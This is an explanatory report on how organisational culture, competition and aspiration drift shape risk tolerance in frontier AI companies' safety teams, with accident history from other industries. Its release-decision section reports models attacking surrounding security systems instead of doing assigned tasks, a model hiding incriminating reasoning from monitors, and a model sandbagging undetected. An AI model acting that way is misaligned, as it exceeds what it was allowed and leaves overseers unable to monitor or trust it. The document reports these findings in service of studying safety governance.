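# Organisational culture and risk tolerance in AI developers' safety teams

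## What risk tolerance means in an AI company, and who sets it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. For example, they check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Someone in the company must then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Laws in California and the European Union require large developers to document how they assess and manage the most serious risks, but companies still mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

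Safety teams do part of the work. These are the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards or advise on release. They follow a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The tests and the policy don't settle every case, so people also rely partly on habit and on what their colleagues treat as normal.

### Organisational culture and safety culture

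Organisational culture means the assumptions, norms and habits that an organisation's members share and teach to newcomers. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the management scholar Edgar Schein (2010) sorted its parts into three levels by how visible they are to an observer.

The top level consists of artifacts, the things a visitor can see and hear. One example in an AI company is the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The middle level consists of the values and rules by which members describe their culture to themselves, such as the statement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we build for safety at every step". The bottom level consists of basic assumptions so familiar that members no longer notice them. Schein regarded these assumptions as the essence of a culture.

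Any example of the third level has to be inferred, since nobody writes such assumptions down. One candidate is the assumption that release is the normal course of events and safety work interrupts it. OpenAI instructs its internal advisers to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm", which fits that assumption but could also reflect the dislike of needless delay found among managers everywhere. Schein's earlier article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* warns that artifacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because an observer sees how people behave and often cannot tell why.

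Another candidate is the assumption behind iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and improving safeguards as problems appear. The practice makes sense only if a company learns much of what it needs to know about danger by letting people use the product. OpenAI lists gradual release to wider groups of users among its possible safeguards. Current and former staff disagree about whether the practice is prudent.

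The narrower term, safety culture, comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give nuclear safety, as an overriding priority, the attention it deserves. That definition describes a good safety culture, so a careless plant would have none. A neutral definition is more useful for comparing companies because it applies to every AI developer, whether its safety culture is good or bad. In this sense, safety culture is the part of an organisation's culture that governs how people notice hazards, report them and weigh them against other goals.

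### Risk tolerance on paper and in practice

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define a risk tolerance as "a well-characterized level of risk that should not be exceeded". They prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. They draw on aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. For AI, they suggest a looser form for now, such as a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

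They knew of no AI developer that had set its tolerance in this way. They argue that developers set it implicitly through the safeguards they choose. Let R(k, c) be the expected yearly harm from a model with capability k and safeguards c. A company with a written tolerance T can work out which safeguards it needs, namely any c for which R(k, c) ≤ T. A company that releases the model without a written tolerance still accepts an expected yearly harm of R(k, c), whatever its value.

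The notation also separates two disputes that are easy to confuse. Two employees may disagree about a release because one would accept more harm, which is a difference over T. They may also accept the same amount of harm but disagree because one trusts the safeguards more, which is a difference over R. Culture could affect either. A team that has stopped hearing bad news, for example, will underestimate R even if it never decided to accept more harm.

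Two OpenAI documents define how severe a harm must be to fall within their scope, but neither sets a maximum probability for such harm. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets the new laws, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It allows OpenAI to release a model when the residual risk, the danger left after safeguards, is within "acceptable levels" with "appropriate safety margins".

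Risk tolerance is best understood as the level of risk an organisation accepts in practice, whether or not it has written that level down. Practice is not always laxer than written policy. OpenAI, for example, reports that it has treated models as past a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out.

### How a release decision proceeds

The clearest recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI judged the model by the thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, even though it was already rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

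Staff first run automated evaluations with pass marks fixed in advance, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and has the best available tools attached. If doubt remains, they can commission deeper work such as attacks by human experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have met those flaws in training, staff built a fresh set of 20 from recent disclosures, and while working through them Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Here staff must make their first judgement without a rule, which is how hard to try before concluding that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI sensibly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, but that does not settle when testers should stop.

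Staff then compare the results with two thresholds. "High" capability would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability would open a new one. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The expert-led work on Astra covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI concluded that the model qualified. The framework sets no number for "many", and OpenAI leaves the finding to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading in this case, but the same wording would have allowed a less cautious one.

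Next, staff compile a report to show that the company's protections work. It matches each route to harm with specific safeguards, gives evidence of how well they perform and estimates the remaining risk. Staff choose both the measure of success and the pass mark. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to test whether each model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Whether 91.5% is good enough depends on the other layers of defence, and OpenAI did not publish a minimum acceptable rate.

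The file then goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of safety leaders from across the company. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so its recommendation depends mostly on what it counts as sufficient. The SAG also considers what rivals have already released, since a dangerous capability already available elsewhere adds less new danger. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not "meaningfully" raise the overall risk, which is also a matter of judgment.

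OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. This can be read as compliance, because Astra was only a suspected case before 1 September and that day's announcement specified the required protections. It can also be read as a written halt that became a partial delay in practice. The rule's wording supports either reading, so the people who applied it had to decide what it required.

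The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and formally accepts any residual risk. This person may decide without the SAG, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". No rule defines when overriding the group's advice would be wrong. Changes to the framework are decided the same way, so the executive who decides whether a model meets the standard also has the main say in setting it.

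The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executive and, according to OpenAI (2025), oversees major releases. The company announced the committee in May 2024 and made it independent that September, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI reported at the time of the o1 model's release that the committee had reviewed its launch criteria and safety results. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", and it decides when that is. *Path to Astra* mentions neither the SAG nor the committee, so readers cannot learn from it whether anyone objected, though the omission is not evidence that the two bodies were idle.

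Finally, companies must judge how much to disclose when they publish, and how prominently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported, alongside favourable findings, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI still released the model, noting that these results came largely from tests in which staff told it to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The decision reflected the company's risk tolerance, since it weighed a known deterioration against other improvements and accepted it. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability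 across settings.

Some of these judgements now come well before release. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and external use.

### Where the safety teams sit

The executives who want a model to ship also choose the people who advise on whether it should. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and also appoints the chair. This is common in companies, but Campos and colleagues recommend a stronger arrangement, with board-level oversight of senior managers and an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions.

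OpenAI has often rearranged its safety staff. It created the SAG and a Preparedness team in December 2023, according to the entry for *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the team by the following spring, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work. By May 2026 the company's governance framework again listed a Head of Preparedness. OpenAI also dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026).

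The largest change came in July 2026, when chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose post became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the merger as a return to an older pattern. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the SAG in 2025, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

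In a memo obtained by WIRED, Chen justified the merger by writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", and release cycles had shortened too. Safety staff who work beside researchers can change how a model learns, while those who join a project only at the end can do little except object. But the same manager is now responsible for both research progress and the warnings that might slow it. Outsiders cannot tell from an organisation chart which effect is larger. OpenAI's August pauses came about a month after the merger, so the new structure did not prevent delay, though it took a serious security incident to prompt them. The departures are also weak evidence, because people leave jobs for many reasons and most of these left in a year of wider executive turnover.

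Other developers divide the authority differently. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions jointly. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned review of its response plans to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. At both companies, as at OpenAI, the people who judged whether the safeguards were adequate worked inside the company.

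### Culture or competition

A release decision includes at least half a dozen judgements about what is good enough. Does an organisation's culture change those judgements, or do competition and profit explain them, so that any group of people in the same jobs would decide much the same?

The companies themselves take the second possibility, competition, seriously. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that OpenAI called in November 2026 for shared safety rules to keep competition for markets from pushing developers into too much risk. If culture matters, companies under similar commercial pressure should judge similar evidence differently, and a company's judgements should shift when its people and routines change but its market does not. If competition is what matters, standards should loosen as rivals catch up, whoever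 runs the safety team. The two explanations are hard to separate because competition also shapes culture. Years of production pressure, the push from schedules, rivals and revenue to finish and ship, can change which objections staff consider reasonable.

No single kind of evidence clearly separates the two. Theories of organisations propose mechanisms, and accident histories from other industries show them operating over years, though historians choose their cases knowing how they ended. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with volunteers who have little at stake. Field studies and surveys cover real technology workers, few of whom decide whether to release a frontier model. Current and former staff have seen such decisions from the inside, but some of them left after losing an argument. Published frameworks and recorded decisions show what companies promised and did, but much less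 about why. Investigators of the 2026 incidents have examined agents' behaviour in detail, but only with the access the companies gave them.

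## Theories of how organisations form preferences about risk

Economists usually take a firm's preferences as given and study how it pursues them. For a release decision, it is harder to explain why one company regards a month of testing as normal and another regards it as a delay. Four theories from the study of organisations and politics offer explanations. Richard Cyert and James March argued that a firm's goals result from bargaining among its members, and March and Zur Shapira later studied how managers' willingness to take risks changes with their results. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky traced people's fears to the institutions they support. Benjamin Schneider looked at who joins an organisation and who leaves it.

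All four theories predate the current AI industry, so applying them to it takes some inference. A useful test case is a technology company that, much like the leading AI developers, hires fast, pays its staff partly in shares and has only a few serious rivals.

### Goals as bargains

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March questioned whether organisations have goals in the way that people do. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. The firm's goals are the terms on which these people agree to keep working together. Members secure one another's cooperation with money and with promises about policy. In an AI company, a safety team might accept a launch date in return for a promise of more computing time on the next model.

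Such bargains leave much of the conflict in place, which Cyert and March called "quasi-resolution of conflict". In their account, each department pursues its own goal and treats it as a level to reach, so a firm can satisfy several goals at once if the levels are modest. Managers also attend to goals at different times, which Cyert and March called "sequential attention". A manufacturer that wants both smooth production and satisfied customers may serve one goal and then the other, without ever working out how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Spare money and time make this easier, because a rich firm can give every department most of what it asks for.

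If these theories are right, a fast-growing AI company will have no stable view of how much speed to give up for safety. It will tighten its controls after an alarming incident and loosen them after a rival's launch, and each move will seem reasonable to the people who make it. Rapid hiring weakens old promises because the new employees did not make them. Paying staff in shares gives nearly everyone, including the safety team, a stake in growth, which strengthens the pro-growth side of the bargaining in every department.

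OpenAI's pauses in August 2026, followed by a release in September, are equally consistent with sequential attention and with a company finding a fault, fixing it and continuing as before. A series of decisions would test the theory better than one episode. The theory would fail for a company that wrote down the maximum risk it would accept and then applied the same figure whether it was ahead of or behind its rivals.

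### How a standard can fall without a decision

An organisation's aspiration level is the result it treats as good enough. *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (Greve, 2003) describes how managers mostly leave things as they are when results are above this level, and look for something to change when results fall below it. The level depends on the firm's own history as well as its competitors. General Motors was still the world's largest carmaker in 1987, but its share of the American car market had fallen from 49% to below 40% in seven years, and its managers felt they were in a crisis. They created a new brand, bought stakes in Asian carmakers and pressed on with a factory programme that eventually cost $40 billion.

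Cyert and March proposed that the aspiration level itself moves. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, set out their rule, which in simplified notation is:

A(t) = a·A(t−1) + b·P(t−1) + c·C(t−1), where a + b + c = 1

A(t) is the aspiration for the coming period and A(t−1) is the previous one. P(t−1) is what the organisation last achieved, and C(t−1) is what comparable organisations last achieved. The weights a, b and c measure how much A(t−1), P(t−1) and C(t−1) each count towards A(t).

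Researchers mostly apply the rule to sales and profits, but organisations can also have aspiration levels for safety. Baum and Dahlin's *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007) compared the accident rates of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 with their aspiration levels. When a railroad's accident rate rose above or fell below its aspiration level, the railroad learned less from its own operating experience.

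For an AI developer, the standard might be days of testing before release. Take an invented company that aims for 30 days. On its last model it managed 20, and its rivals test for 7. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its next aspiration is:

0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 7 = 22.4 days

Suppose the company then tests for only 15 days while its rivals stay at 7. The following aspiration is:

0.5 × 22.4 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 7 = 17.1 days

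After two releases, the company's target has fallen by over 40%, although nobody decided to lower it. The company missed its target by 10 days on the first release and by 7.4 days on the second, so it improved relative to its target even though it tested for five fewer days.

Because the weights sum to 1, each new aspiration is an average and cannot exceed the largest of the three numbers that go into it. This limit matters more for safety than for sales, because firms often sell more than they planned, which raises the next sales target, but few are likely to test a model for longer than planned while a launch is waiting. If a developer never tests for longer than its standard requires and its rivals test for less time than that, its standard can only fall.

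Even a company that always meets its own target drifts this way. If P equals A, the rule reduces to A(t) = 0.8 × A(t−1) + 0.2 × 7. The gap between the company's standard and its rivals' practice shrinks by a fifth with each release and roughly halves after three. In the long run, the company's standard settles at seven days, as it would for any positive value of c.

An incident can raise the standard temporarily. Suppose one prompts the company to test a model for 45 days instead of 15. The extra 30 days add 0.3 × 30 = 9 days to the next aspiration. If practice then returns to 15 days, the addition shrinks to 4.5 days at the following release and 2.25 at the one after that. This kind of drift resembles the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a breach of a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In the formula, however, the company's own practice is enough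 to move the standard, even without a run of good luck.

The weights also help to describe the dispute between culture and competition. A company with a large a holds to its own past standard, which is part of what people mean by a strong culture, while a company with a large c follows its rivals regardless of who works there. Market pressure can cause this, but institutional theorists argue that firms also copy one another to look respectable. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would keep the standard fixed, which is roughly the purpose of a written rule. OpenAI's written policy gives c some weight, because it allows the company, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards after a less careful rival's release.

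Estimates of the weights differ widely between industries. According to Sinha and colleagues, Greve's best fit in one study gave the industry's performance a weight of 0.8, while Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002) found that a bank's branches relied most on their own previous targets. Sinha and colleagues also tested the original formula on teams of MBA students who ran simulated battery companies and set a sales target for each year. The researchers could therefore observe aspirations directly, whereas most studies infer them from past results.

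The data covered 336 simulated firms and 1,457 firm-years. A firm's latest sales had by far the largest weight in setting its next target, at 1.31, while the comparison with the industry had no clear effect. The previous target had a small negative weight, −0.21. The three weights summed to 0.78, so the researchers rejected the rule that they sum to 1. A model with separate benchmarks for a firm's own history and for its industry fitted better. The game bankrupted teams that missed their targets badly, which gave teams that had aimed too high a good reason to aim low next time, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to real companies. The results count against Cyert and March's exact formula but are consistent with the general idea of drift, since the next target depended mostly on recent sales.

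The idea would be wrong about an AI developer that kept the same testing standard through several releases in which neither its own testing nor its rivals' met that standard.

### Ambition and survival

Decision theory describes a careful risk taker as someone who weighs each possible outcome by its probability. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared this description with studies of how executives behave. Managers were quite insensitive to probability estimates. Their decisions depended heavily on which performance targets they were focused on, and they sharply distinguished gambling from taking risks, which they saw as part of the job. If AI executives are similar, a better estimate of the chance of disaster may change their decisions less than decision theory would suggest.

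March and Shapira (1992) modelled how managers' attention affects the risks they take. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) explains that the model has two reference points, the aspiration level and a survival point below which the organisation fails. As results fall further below the aspiration level, managers may take more risk if they focus on closing the gap, or less if they focus on the danger of failure.

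A theory with two reference points, a target and a survival point, can explain either risk-taking or caution after the event, so it predicts little unless researchers specify in advance which point managers will watch. Audia and Greve proposed that managers watch the nearer one, and that large resources move the survival point further away. For example, suppose two firms each aim for an income of 100 and earn 80, but the rich firm would fail at 20 and the poor one at 75. The rich firm is 20 short of its target and 60 above its survival point, so its managers would watch the target and take risks. The poor firm is only 5 above its survival point, so its managers would become cautious. The theory has some experimental support. The first of the four randomised studies in *Aspirations or survival* found that people who focused on an aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when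 they were below it than when they were above it.

On this theory, a large AI developer with patient investors should accept more risk when it falls behind, while a small one with a few months of cash left should avoid any risk that might put it out of business. When there are only a few rivals, each launch can change the target for the others. Pay in shares gives much of the staff a personal reason to watch the company's valuation, and new recruits may watch it most closely because their shares have had the least time to gain value. The theory would be weakened if developers were equally willing to release doubtful models when leading and when trailing, or if rich and poor developers reacted to setbacks in the same way.

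### Field tests in radio, shipbuilding and aviation

For three decades the theory of aspiration levels was widely accepted but had little evidence behind it. According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), that began to change in 1993, when Henrich Greve realised he could test the theory with data on radio stations' market shares and format changes, which he had gathered for another purpose. Changing format, for example from rock to news, is risky because a station may lose its current listeners without winning new ones.

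In Greve's 1998 results, as he and Audia later summarised them, falling performance made stations take more risk whether they were above or below their aspiration level, but the effect was weaker below it. Stations in trouble therefore reacted less to further declines than the theory predicts. In his 2003 book, Greve reported a similar imbalance more widely, with better results often cutting the rate of change considerably and an equal deterioration barely raising it. He concluded that managers tend to believe all is well until they see strong proof that it isn't. If this holds for safety, a company whose products are selling well will seldom re-examine how it tests them.

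Greve then studied Japanese shipbuilding. *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003) separated the search for new products from the decision to launch them. He argued that poor results and spare resources both lead firms to spend more on research, but that managers launch what they find when poor results have made them more tolerant of risk. This distinction matters for AI companies, which may have a model ready well before they decide to release it. *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (Greve, 2003) used growth in production assets, such as shipyard machinery, as its outcome. Greve's book, which draws on this work, reports that firms below their aspiration level do more research, innovate more and invest more.

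Audia and Greve used the same industry to test the survival point. They followed 11 listed shipbuilders, with between 538 and 78,104 employees, from 1974 to 1995 (178 firm-years). The risky choice was to expand a yard, because demand for ships swings widely and a firm cannot easily sell specialised machinery or dismiss workers with guaranteed lifetime employment.

Audia and Greve found that when return on equity fell below a firm's own historical aspiration, small firms expanded less and large firms expanded more. For investment in machinery, these reactions cancelled out across all firms, leaving no clear average effect. When they used return on assets instead, small firms again held back, while large firms either took more risk or did not clearly react. These differences remained after they controlled for cash flow, so they do not simply reflect small firms' lack of ready money. They also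 found that expansion strained the finances of small firms but not of large ones, which gave managers of small firms good reason to be afraid.

The shipbuilders compared themselves with their own past and paid little attention to the industry average, whereas comparison with competitors had strong effects in radio. Audia and Greve suggest that this is because shipyards differ greatly from one another, while radio stations are much alike. AI developers seem closer to the radio stations because they sell similar products and publish scores on the same tests. They therefore probably give competitors' performance a large weight (c), though this is a guess based on two industries.

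All of these studies measure risks to the firm's own money or market position. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model imposes much of the risk on other people, and a firm willing to take one kind of risk may not be willing to take the other. Research on airlines examines risks closer to the second kind.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, as The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports. Accident risk was highest in airlines very close to their financial targets. It fell as they moved further away in either direction, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. One plausible reason is that a small saving on maintenance or training can get an airline past a target it has nearly reached, but makes no difference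 to one well above or far below its target.

Vibha Gaba and Greve studied what airlines do after accidents. A common response is to replace aircraft models that seem less safe, which is expensive. The researchers, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety*, say the question becomes "how safe can we afford to be?" INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* reports that less profitable airlines did more, even though they could less easily afford it, because they were more worried about survival.

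This contradicts the belief that financial pressure always erodes safety. It also shows a limit to sequential attention, because managers who were short of profit still attended to safety instead of waiting for profits to recover. The mechanism probably depends on the visibility of airline accidents. The public learns whose aircraft crashed, and passengers can book with another airline. Where harm from an AI model is slow to appear or hard to trace to one developer, a struggling company has less reason to see poor safety as a threat to its survival.

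### Learning what to fear

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Douglas and the political scientist Wildavsky argued that people cannot attend to every hazard and tend to select those that help them defend their preferred way of living together. Wildavsky extended this into a general account of preferences in *Choosing Preferences by Constructing Institutions* (1987), arguing that people form many preferences from few clues by using their social relations as a guide. An employee who knows little about a new hazard can still form a view of it by asking whom it would discredit and whose authority it would strengthen.

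The theory sorts institutions by two features: how far rules and ranks constrain people, and how strongly people belong to a group with clear boundaries. This gives four types:

| Type of institution | Rules and ranks | Group boundary | What its members tend to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Strong | Strong | Disorder and disregard for proper authority |
| Egalitarian | Weak | Strong | Hazards that powerful organisations impose on others |
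| Individualist | Weak | Weak | Limits on competition and enterprise |
| Fatalist | Strong | Weak | Nothing in particular, since precautions seem pointless |

One company can contain several of Wildavsky's cultural types. Pay in shares and competition for computing time would make an AI developer's research and product teams more individualist, and individualists see new technology mainly as an opportunity. A compliance department is more hierarchical. A safety team that sees itself as the guardian of a mission may be closer to the egalitarian type. If a test shows that a model can hide its reasoning from monitors, researchers may see an engineering problem, compliance staff may ask who approved the exception, and the safety team may see a reason to stop. On Wildavsky's account, sharing more data will not fully settle this disagreement, because the three groups are defending different social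 arrangements.

New recruits should pick up the fears of the unit they join, so rapid hiring alone would not change those fears much. Having few rivals could matter more. When staff can name the competitor they distrust, they may come to see that competitor's success as the main danger and a fast release as a safety measure.

This theory can easily become circular, as when an observer calls a team individualist because it dismisses a hazard, then explains the dismissal by the team's individualism. A fair test would first record who can give orders to whom and how separate the group is, and then ask its members what they fear. The theory would fail if people's fears depended on their technical knowledge and had little to do with their unit, or if staff who moved from a safety team to a product team kept their old fears for years. Wildavsky first applied the theory to left-right politics and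 public perceptions of danger, so applying it to departments of a firm extends it.

### Who joins and who leaves

Schneider, an organisational psychologist, reversed Wildavsky's order of explanation, claiming that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). In his theory, people apply to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, so the staff grow more alike over time. The founders start this cycle by choosing the first recruits.

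The last step can make a team much bolder without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 people in a team of 100 are cautious about release. Each year 30% of the cautious members and 10% of the others leave, and the company hires replacements with the same mix of views as the people who stayed. After one year, 28 of the 40 cautious members and 54 of the 60 others remain, so the cautious share is 34%. It falls to 29% after two years and 24% after three.

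Rapid hiring makes attraction and selection the most influential parts of Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition cycle, because in a company that doubles every year few people have been there long enough to become disillusioned and leave. Pay in shares attracts people who expect the company to grow, and may keep dissenters until their shares vest, so that departures come in bursts. Because there are few rivals, those who leave may gather in another company or start one, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. The cycle should therefore make staff within each developer more alike and increase the differences between developers. A team of similar people may also underestimate risk, since they are likely to overlook the same things.

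The evidence for attraction is thin. *Do People Make the Place?* studied people who had job offers from two organisations and asked which they would take. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose differently. Other research offers some direct evidence that staff grow more alike over time, but similar personalities do not guarantee similar views about dangerous technology. The theory would fail for AI companies if the people who left held the same views on risk as those who stayed, or if a company's decisions stayed the same after most of its staff had changed.

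Schneider and Wildavsky also disagree about what happens when a company reorganises. When OpenAI placed its safety teams under its research leadership in July 2026, Wildavsky would have expected the same people to start judging hazards differently, whereas Schneider would have expected little change until some people left and others arrived. Several senior safety staff left at about the same time, so only repeated interviews or surveys of those who stayed could separate the effect of the reorganisation from that of the departures.

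### Would competition produce the same decisions anyway?

Competition may leave a company's risk preferences with little effect on what it does, even if the theories above are correct. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that firms which fail to maximise profit lose ground to those that do, so the survivors behave as if they were maximising profit, whatever their managers believe. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a developer in a close race will cut its testing to about the same level whether cautious or bold people run it. If cautious people refuse, the company will replace them or fall behind.

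Suppose each extra day of testing costs a company L in lost sales and reduces its expected losses from accidents by B. B shrinks as testing goes on, and a profit-seeking company tests until B has fallen to L. When a rival comes close, L rises and testing gets shorter. Harm to outsiders affects the decision only if courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it. Even the falling standard in the invented example could be a sensible response to rivals who have made delay more expensive. This explanation is simpler than any of the four theories and predicts the general direction of events about as well.

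Its weak point is B, which nobody knows when the accident is rare. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, a company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it has about a 99% chance. A company can therefore learn very little from ten years without a disaster about which figure is right, although one is ten times the other. A firm that misjudges demand loses money within months, but a firm that misjudges a rare disaster may prosper for years. Two companies that both want to maximise profit can thus choose very different amounts of testing, and their assumptions and habits can influence that choice.

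The selection argument also works best when there are many small firms with thin margins. A handful of developers with rich investors can move somewhat more slowly than competition favours, at least for a time. Cyert and March would add that a firm's profit goal is itself a bargain between people who disagree about how soon the profit should arrive.

Those who attribute risk preferences to culture usually reply that firms under similar pressure behave differently, and field studies partly support this. Shipbuilders in the same country and market reacted to poor results in opposite ways, and some airlines changed their fleets more than others after accidents. However, the differences researchers measured between these firms were in size and profitability. These are economic circumstances, so someone who attributes risk preferences to competition can accept the findings without accepting that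 culture plays a role.

Culture is needed to explain only the differences that remain once such circumstances are accounted for. Audia and Greve found lasting differences between firms in machinery investment that their measures of size, age, finances and market conditions did not explain. They found no significant differences of this kind in the overall expansion of yards. Culture is only one possible explanation for the differences in machinery investment, since a good location or a loyal customer would produce the same pattern in the data.

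On this evidence, competition probably determines whether most firms take more or less risk, while conditions inside each firm affect how much their risk-taking changes. Researchers have documented the financial conditions much better than the cultural ones. A sharper test for AI would compare how much several developers cut testing after the same launch by a rival. If competition explains nearly everything, the cuts should match what each developer stood to lose by waiting. If culture matters, some developers should consistently test for longer than their finances predict, across releases, until their people or routines change.

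## What accident histories in other industries show

The studies of shipyards and airlines measured money and accidents, but not what staff believed about danger. Investigators can often learn this after a major accident, because they can demand memos, test reports and meeting records that organisations normally keep private.

The best-known history of this kind concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards and summarised her findings in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Her sources, listed in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), included over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and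 transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA's engineers had not expected flights to damage the boosters. When O-rings came back eroded after one flight, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then ran tests, fixed a cause specific to that flight and calculated that the joint could tolerate the damage. NASA required them to classify every component as an "Acceptable Risk" before a launch, so their conclusion became the official position. From then on, they judged new damage against damage they had already accepted.

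Each safe flight seemed to prove them right. One booster manager later explained that erosion "was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight" (quoted in Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*). Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan describes the damage as occasional and apparently random, which made it easy to explain away. This description fits the early flights better than the later ones. By the count Sedlar and colleagues cite, engineers found erosion on 14 of the 24 earlier missions, five of them among the first 14 and nine among the last ten.

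People outside the group did not intervene, even though NASA had reviewers whose job was to challenge each risk assessment. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the booster group for engineering data on its component. They could question what the group presented but were unlikely to notice its assumptions. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary division of work hides information even when nobody is trying to conceal it.

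The evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected about −1°C. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, advised NASA to wait because they had too little test data to know whether the seals would work below 12°C. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the advice by telephone. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' hurried charts and were unusually harsh in their criticism. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers and came back recommending launch. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. Some people there had expected NASA to call off the launch, but the engineers were unaware of this.

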